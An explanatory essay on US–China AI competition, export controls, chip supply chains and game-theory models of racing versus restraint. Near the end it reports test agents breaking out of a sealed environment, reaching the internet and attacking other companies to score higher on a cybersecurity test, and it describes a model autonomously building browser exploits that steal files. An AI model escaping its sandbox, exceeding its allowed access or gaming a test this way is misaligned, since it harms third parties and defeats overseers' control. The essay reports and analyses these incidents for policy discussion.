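# Export controls and national competition over AI: why states resist binding limits on their leading developers

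## What states compete over and what they can restrict

States compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Both governments treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security. The United States has tried to protect its lead with export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 these controls have covered advanced AI chips bound for China. Binding limits on what a country's own companies may build, train or release are much rarer, though a technology dangerous enough to keep from a rival might seem dangerous enough to regulate at home. The reasons governments give for combining the two policies start from how companies make AI.

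### Models, weights and compute

The systems at issue are large models like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, which the program multiplies and adds to turn a question into an answer. Training starts with random weights. The program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Further rounds of training reward results such as good answers and working code. The final weights are the product, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

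Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, measures how much of this arithmetic a developer can do. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. (Many current models use only part of their weights for each fragment, which lowers the figure.) One Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so the job would take one chip about 9,500 years, or 100,000 chips about five weeks. Running the finished model takes much less compute, roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of output, but the developer has to run it for every user, every day.

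The leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist devote between 54% and 62% of their spending to chips and computing time, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

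Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead AI development as of December 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly matched its score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models at cybersecurity tasks, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places it six or seven months behind the best closed models. Europe's most prominent developer is the French company Mistral.

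One experiment on GLM-5.3, which anyone can download for free, shows why a security official would care who has such weights. Software makers often publish a fix for a flaw before the fix reaches users' machines, which gives attackers time to exploit it. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch AI's researchers tested the model on such flaws in the web browser Firefox, in an offline environment. Working back from the published fixes without human input, the model built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

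### From a design to a data centre

Governments that want to hold a rival back have concentrated on chips because chips are physical goods that are expensive and very hard to make, while model weights are files that are easy to copy.

Nvidia, in California, is the largest designer of AI chips. By late 2025 its products made up about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five biggest designers had shipped, and over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia owns no factory for its chips, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan.

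TSMC builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. For the finest patterns it needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print features smaller than a virus. One machine can weigh 165 tons, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The finished wafer is cut into logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before the chip ships.

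A logic die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so each chip also carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then sets the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Server makers mount the packaged chips in racks, and a data centre links thousands of them to work on one model. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

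A single firm controls all or nearly all of each of three steps in this chain (EUV machines, leading-edge fabrication and advanced packaging), and three firms make HBM. Advanced packaging and HBM are scarcer than leading-edge fabrication. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the four leading US designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phone and PC chips are made in the same factories, and an AI company that wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker. But the four designers took some 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging by late 2025, and nearly all the HBM in the second half of that year. By then HBM made up about two-thirds of a chip's component costs, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

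Scarcity of that kind gives a government leverage. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, which looks like stockpiling before new US controls effectively closed the Chinese market. Much of this leverage depends on other countries, though. The critical factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so American controls on them work only as far as those governments cooperate or American rules can reach foreign goods that depend on US technology. Huawei, which the controls cut off from TSMC, now builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. China remains more exposed than the United States to a break in chip supplies, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

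A cut-off can weaken a rival even if the rival keeps all the chips it already owns. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years. If that pace holds, in five years a developer limited to today's generation of chips will pay about four times as much for the hardware to do a given amount of work as a competitor who can buy new chips. The median leading chip design since 2017 was last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after the chip's release. Controls on new sales therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one later, unless the rival learns to make its own chips.

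### How a licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Suppose an American firm wants to sell advanced AI chips to a Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia.

1. The seller classifies the item. Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the US control list, with thresholds of performance that decide which chips fall under it.
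2. The seller looks up the destination. Since 19 November 2026 these chips need a licence for Malaysia, as they do for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there: the chips may travel on to a buyer whom the rules exclude. Had the buyer's ultimate parent company been American, the seller could have reported the sale instead.
3. The seller checks who the customer is and what the customer will do with the chips, and whether any licence exception applies.
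4. If none does, the seller applies through BIS's online system and waits.
5. The government approves the licence or denies it. With approval the chips may ship. Without it, shipping them breaks the law.

Officials must presume denial for some exports but review applications for others case by case, which lets the government be stricter in some years than in others.

The five-country requirement comes from a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, which also extends licensing to some chips that never enter China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues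 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, confirms that the group includes China. Officials decide these applications case by case. BIS already required a licence to ship such chips to a Chinese company's own sites abroad. The new rule adds remote access, where the company rents chips over a network and imports nothing. The bureau says it fears that this computing power could train models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It left out commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for a shopper or a social media user, saying that they pose no comparable threat.

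The rule's text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors"; an "SI chip" in a US document is an AI chip. Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Developers normally use that term for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but the order does not claim that present technology does so. According to Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the order changes the vocabulary of federal agencies but not the legal definition of AI. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had yet to switch.

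### Four kinds of restriction

A government worried about AI can respond in four ways. It can restrict a rival through export controls. It can restrict its own developers through binding constraints, which are legal limits on what a developer may build, train or release, with a penalty for breach. It can ask those developers for voluntary commitments, which no court or treaty body can enforce. Or it can agree on limits with the rival by treaty. The United States has a very uneven record across these four options.

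Many of the existing restrictions are export controls. The November rule on remote access is the latest in a series that began with chip-making equipment and particular companies, expanded to advanced AI chips in 2022, tightened in 2023, reached Nvidia's made-for-China H20 chip in April 2025 and loosened in part later that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as keeping sensitive technology from uses that "threaten U.S. national security". But the legal duty to get a licence falls on sellers and data-centre operators, many of them American, so the US government is willing to restrict its own companies. It tells Nvidia which customers to refuse, and Nvidia loses the sales. Yet it has avoided a rule about which models Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may train. Any explanation of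 the resistance to binding limits has to account for that difference, which a general dislike of regulation does not.

The federal government has preferred to seek voluntary commitments from its developers. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers give the government access to models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) judges this the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed an accord at the White House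 in September, which is also voluntary.

US federal law has almost no binding constraints, and the current American example is a state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the invented model above would just exceed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, or face fines. These duties are legally binding, but they leave developers largely free to train and release what they like, so the act only partly fits the definition. The federal government has resisted even this. According to a legal note on JD Supra, a later executive order seeks a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of state laws, but a president cannot override a state's statute by order alone; that typically requires Congress. There are more binding constraints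 outside the United States, chiefly because of the European Union's AI Act, which also attaches duties to models above a set amount of training compute.

No treaty in force limits what American and Chinese developers may train or release. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement about one use of AI, with no means of enforcement. The United States has since become more opposed to anything broader. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid creating new international governance structures for AI. According to Wiley Rein's summary, his reason was that such structures could constrain innovation.

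## The argument that limits at home hand the lead to a rival

The reason US officials usually give for not binding their own developers is China. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Leading in AI brings a large military and economic advantage.
2. A rival is close behind and will not hold back.
3. Binding constraints would slow our own developers by more than a trivial amount.
4. The lead would therefore pass to the rival.

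Conclusion: we should not bind our developers.

The first three premises are empirical, although the first is about the future. Whether the fourth follows from them depends on the sizes of the lead and the delays. If the lead is L months, and over the same period the constraints delay the leading country by D months and export controls delay the rival by C months, the new lead is L − D + C. The rival gets ahead only if D is larger than L + C. A country nine months ahead that loses one month to safety testing is still eight months ahead. The conclusion also requires the value judgement that losing the lead would be worse than whatever the constraints would prevent.

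### Who makes it

President Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. When a reporter asked whether it should, Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation but named none (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", so long as the country did not lose its edge over China. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar" and now co-chairman of its science and technology council, had warned that overregulation could lose America its lead of six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Tim Scott,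 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said "Losing this race is not an option" when he opened a December hearing on chip smuggling (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Some laboratory leaders hold the first two premises at least as firmly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a statement on the competition with China, calls it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

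Chinese planning documents support the first premise in a milder, economic form. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning body, has since compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In public, Chinese officials complain more about American limits on China than about the danger of limits at home. When Amodei called for a slowdown and asked that China be sold no powerful chips, the commerce ministry called it proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, who thinks that once people describe AI as the technology that settles national security, an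 AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". This plausibly explains why any government might hesitate to restrain such a company.

### One premise, several policies

Sacks and Amodei agree that leading in AI matters enormously, but they disagree about chip exports and safety rules. Sacks opposes most safety rules and favours selling American chips widely, because to him winning means that the world runs on American technology. Amodei rejects this view. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", and asks for tighter chip controls and binding rules at home. Under his proposal, an outside body would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government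 could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, also wants both. At the December hearing, she called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI and attacked Nvidia's sales to China, as Hendrix's transcript shows. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, sees the same rivalry as a reason to seek a treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), he argues that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to obtain a slowdown on both sides.

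Amodei sees export controls and regulation at home as dependent on each other. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he said that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary. Export controls hold back the adversary, which gives developers time to work on safety. On that view, a government that restricts chip exports has more room to regulate its own companies. American officials have concluded roughly the opposite.

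### What a lead is worth

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on other states and stop them from catching up. Transformer traces the idea's influence in Washington to the Biden years, when officials worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, might arrive soon and suddenly. To illustrate such an advantage, Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research, 10 million to intelligence and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind such a power could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

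Three years is several times the lead that Sacks claims, so the comparison matters for present policy only if small leads grow. They might, because AI systems now help build their successors, so a developer with better systems may improve faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that provoked Trump's remark, Amodei writes that this process, recursive self-improvement, is starting across the industry.

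Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks officials are wrong to focus on which country invents new technology first. In his book on the rise of great powers, he argues that the leading countries of past industrial revolutions did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions, but used broad education and training to help spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, as he explained to Wang (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*. He expects AI to take decades to spread in the same way, a process described as a "diffusion marathon" in an interview reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026).

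Ding had already measured the distinction for the Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries, into two groups. For innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs, China's average rank was 13.8, close to America's 11.9. For diffusion capacity, the ability to put breakthroughs to use, China's average fell to 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. Other figures also showed China behind in diffusion. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Only 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Ding thinks analysts once overrated the Soviet Union by counting its inventions and ignoring how poorly it spread them.

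If he is right, a few months' lead in the best model matters little, and a few weeks' delay caused by a rule matters even less. Ding told the senators that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

Ding's evidence has aged, though. Most of the figures date from 2017 to 2021, and in the same testimony he estimated that Chinese language models were years behind, while Sacks now puts them months behind. Others doubt that China is still bad at spreading technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay that shares Ding's view of regulation, argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because of its strength in manufacturing and its government's power to override objections. Ding also limited his claim to long-run economic growth. He allowed that being first may matter more for military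 power, which is the part of the premise that most worries security officials.

Those who expect a decisive advantage can add that an AI that designed better AI and put it to use would break the historical pattern, since steam engines did neither for themselves. But military dominance requires more than a better model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained units. He argues that an advantage matters when it lasts beyond the next model release and lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as break into weapons systems undetected.

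Evidence on two questions would help settle the dispute. The first is whether the gap between leading and following developers grows as AI takes over more of the research. If the gap stays at a few months while the models improve enormously, leads do not compound. The second is whether countries with slightly better models get noticeably more out of them in factories and armies than countries that use older models well.

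### What China is racing towards

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a race towards decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction" because it misdescribes what China is doing and could bring about such a race by alarming both sides. Transformer's article, whose author wrote a longer paper with him, sets out the evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting AI into industry, and its pressing concerns are economic growth and an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led sprint for AGI would require. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion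 in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they are pursuing AGI, and a government may have goals it does not publish. The larger problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique is that limits at home could hand the lead to a rival even without a race in his sense. A Chinese company that cares only about cheap factory software could still overtake an American one that had stopped. His evidence is stronger against the assumption that China would refuse any limit, because a government that sees AI as something like electricity has less reason to risk everything on being first.

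At the White House on 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that China has the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump posted the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi's statement does not commit China to any limits. Only an offer of equal limits, with some way to check them, would show whether China would hold back.

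Companies have their own reasons to argue that limits at home would hand the lead to a rival. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one of them later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer has collected these and many other examples. The companies' interest does not make the claim false, but because they share that interest, officials cannot treat each company's repetition of the claim as independent evidence.

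The same argument can evidently work in both the US and China, with each side citing the other. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the new US AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Later measurements of the gap between the two countries' models may revise Sacks's figure. Beijing's intentions are harder to measure, but some signs of them would be visible from outside. The premise would become much stronger if Beijing began to concentrate chips in one national project, and weaker if it delayed a domestic model on safety grounds while an American competitor went ahead.

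### What rules cost a leading developer

The third premise has had little quantitative study, though much depends on it. Astral Codex Ten works through one estimate for rules like those that California and New York have adopted or debated. Under these rules, large developers publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report the results.

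- Two non-profit groups that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A company that pays higher salaries might spend $25 million.
- The essay forecasts that training a next-generation model would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth.
- People at AI companies told the author that the real burden lies in complexity, staff and delay, and suggested ten times as much, or 1% of training costs.
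- A second round of rules, with outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

With ten times China's computing power, the United States could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times as large.

The essay treats a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years. If progress follows the logarithm of compute, a 2% increase in cost sets a developer back by three to six days. That estimate would have to be far too low for the delay to matter. But ten separate rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training, and the delay would then be about four to seven months, most of the lead that Sacks claims.

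This reasoning treats safety rules as an expense, but a rule can also delay a release. If it keeps a finished model off the market for two months, the developer loses two months of sales however many chips it owns. Export controls caused such a delay in 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with them (Fortune 2026). By November a successor, Fable 5.2, had set the record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. One company's recovery proves little, particularly since a developer can go on training new models while it withholds an old one. Still, the administration warns against slowing American developers, yet for reasons of national security it imposed an interruption longer than the delay equivalent to the expense of testing, on the estimate above.

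Badly written rules can also waste effort. Amodei reports from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety framework that when a company fixes requirements in advance, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the work, while the largest risks are left out. A statute is also much harder to rewrite than a company's framework. He gives this as his reason for having supported only transparency laws until 2026.

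Some proposals, however, are meant to slow developers down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's second essay on pacing, which appeared around the start of December 2026, lists a speed limit on AI that improves AI among its principles for legislation. The premise that limits slow developers down is true of such a proposal but probably false of disclosure and basic testing requirements, and a good argument against a pause does not count against a duty to test.

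Astral Codex Ten treats laws on the use of AI as a greater concern than limits on its developers. One example is Colorado's 2024 act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that let AI make decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. The costs of such laws fall on thousands of small users, some of whom may give up on AI. These laws could do more harm than a rule that binds five rich laboratories, if Ding is right about what makes a country strong.

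The companies know how many days each required test adds between the end of training and release, and how many engineers it occupies. Those figures would settle this premise, and a government could require the companies to report them.

### When a delay loses the lead

In a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei accepts a version of the fourth premise. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because a China that got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". He had earlier told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. The same fraction of a six-to-nine-month lead is about two months.

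Yet Amodei also writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the entire lead Sacks describes. By Amodei's own reasoning, the United States could not take that much time unless it first widened its lead or China slowed down too. His plan therefore includes a stage of global coordination, and the need for a wider lead explains why he argues so hard for denying chips to China even though he wants slower progress at home.

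Chips appear to matter far more than safety rules. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power that the United States and China would each add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be 10, and if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips, it would be about 2. These forecasts come from supporters of strict controls, but even with a large error, the differences would be much bigger than a change from 10 to 9.8. On these numbers, anyone who opposes safety rules because of the race has a much stronger reason to oppose chip sales. Sacks opposes the rules but supports the sales, because he thinks it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own.

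Some analysts argue that the United States might lose almost nothing by slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI scientists and experiments at once. It can also run more AI workers in its economy and military. This advantage would last through a period of slower progress and then let the United States speed up again.

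Parrack lists three ways the slowdown could fail. Export controls might collapse while it is under way, the United States might misjudge its lead and find itself behind, or China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. Pooling weakens the case for a slowdown less than it seems to, because if three American companies split the country's compute equally, each would still have three times as much as all of China. The risk of misjudging the lead depends on how well outsiders can measure unreleased Chinese systems.

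Catching up is also different from overtaking. Astral Codex Ten observes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly, so an American delay would partly delay China too. The fourth premise would gain support if a follower kept its full speed while the leader paused.

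### A winner without control

Even granting all four premises, the conclusion does not follow if the winning developer cannot control the system it builds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed environment, got onto the internet and attacked at least two other companies to score higher on a test of cybersecurity skills (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines.

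Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, while assuming in his writing on China that whichever state owns the same systems will control them. The first premise rests on the same assumption, since a lead in AI is an advantage only for a country that can control its AI.

A government therefore has to weigh two dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of limits raises the chance of China taking the lead by five percentage points and lowers the chance of an uncontrollable system by two. The limits are worth having if an uncontrollable system is more than two and a half times as bad as a Chinese lead. People who agree on every fact about chips, models and costs can still disagree about that trade. Those who think an uncontrollable system could end in human extinction will accept it easily, while those who think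 such a system is a fantasy will reject any limits that raise China's chances.

Defenders of the conclusion reply, with good reason, that if American developers hold back, a less careful Chinese one may build the dangerous system anyway, and the United States will have given up its lead without becoming any safer. Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the risks that "US companies are carefully preventing". "Carefully" is hard to accept after July, and he concedes that less severe incidents have occurred at Anthropic. But as long as American companies are ahead, the first system to reach a dangerous level will probably be American, so limits at home would apply to it.

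The companies face the same problem among themselves. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, and they say competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. When executives took up the cause, Sacks replied that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. A binding American law would solve this part of the problem because it would hold back OpenAI, Google and Anthropic equally.

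No government stands above the United States and China in that way. A real slowdown would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, as Anthropic says in a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Salib warns that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made much the same objection to Amodei's plan, saying that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

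## When racing pays and when restraint pays

Xiang's objection to Amodei's plan points to an old problem in international relations called the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. When one country tries to get ahead in order to be safe, its rival, which may also want only to be safe, feels threatened and does the same. No authority above them can enforce a promise to stop. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when this happens and when states can avoid it. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked that their own ships already threatened German trade and colonies.

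Jervis also reprints part of a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared three cases: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. On that comparison, Britain should build. The author never considered the case in which neither builds. People who argue that domestic limits give a rival the lead often leave out the equivalent case, in which neither side races.

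### Attack, defence and AI

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend its own. Waiting is then dangerous, and even a peaceful state may strike early. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, as forts do from tanks, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Its neighbours also get a warning if it starts to buy offensive weapons.

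The worst combination is when attack has the advantage and observers can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to this, mostly because of what its leaders believed. They had watched Bismarck win quick, easy wars and expected the next one to be similar. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, and if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The safest combination is when defence has the advantage and observers can tell the weapons apart. Missile submarines came close to this in the 1970s. They could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, but were little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so neither superpower had to match the other's fleet.

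Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence. The same model can help an intruder exploit a flaw in a browser, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, or help the browser's maker fix it. AI would be most dangerous if it could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, because a country that expected to lose its means of retaliation might strike first.

Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart, because one general-purpose model can plan deliveries or air strikes. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider the two uses nearly indistinguishable for AI in general, but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, which would currently need the very largest data centres. With today's AI, governments are therefore in one of Jervis's two worse situations. Whether they are in the worst one depends on the balance between offence and defence, which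 they can only guess at, as the leaders of 1914 did.

### An example in numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing, which means leaving their developers free to go as fast as they can, and holding back, which means binding them to limits. Each scores 70 points if both hold back and 50 if both race. If only one races, it scores 100 and the other scores 20. Racing also endangers everyone. If either state races, a disaster that costs each of them 500 points occurs with probability p, and it is no likelier if both race than if one does. Subtracting the expected loss, 500 × p, from these invented scores gives A's average result:

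| Choices | No risk | p = 0.02 | p = 0.06 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A races, B holds back | 100 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| A holds back, B races | 20 | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| Both race | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

At p = 0.02, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It scores 90 instead of 70 if B holds back, and 40 instead of 10 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and score 40, although both would have scored 70 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help if nobody can enforce it, because each state gains by breaking it. Many defenders of racing see AI this way. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post that disputes this view, sums it up as "if we don't build it, then they will".

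At p = 0.06, racing alone is worth as much as holding back together. Above that point, A no longer wants to race if it is sure that B will not. But if B does race, A still gains 30 points by racing too, since the danger is there anyway. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and both states prefer mutual restraint. Jervis explains this game with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit too, even though he would rather have stag.

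Whether A should hold back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. Call that probability q. At p = 0.10, A's average payoff is 70q − 30(1 − q) if it holds back and 50q if it races. Holding back is better only if 100q − 30 is greater than 50q, so q must exceed 0.6. If A is 55% confident that B will hold back, it should race, even though it knows that mutual racing would leave both states with nothing.

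For any p, racing gains A 30 points, and it adds an expected loss of 500p only if B would otherwise have held back. A should therefore hold back if q × 500p is greater than 30, which means q must exceed 0.06/p. If p doubles to 0.20, that threshold falls to 30%.

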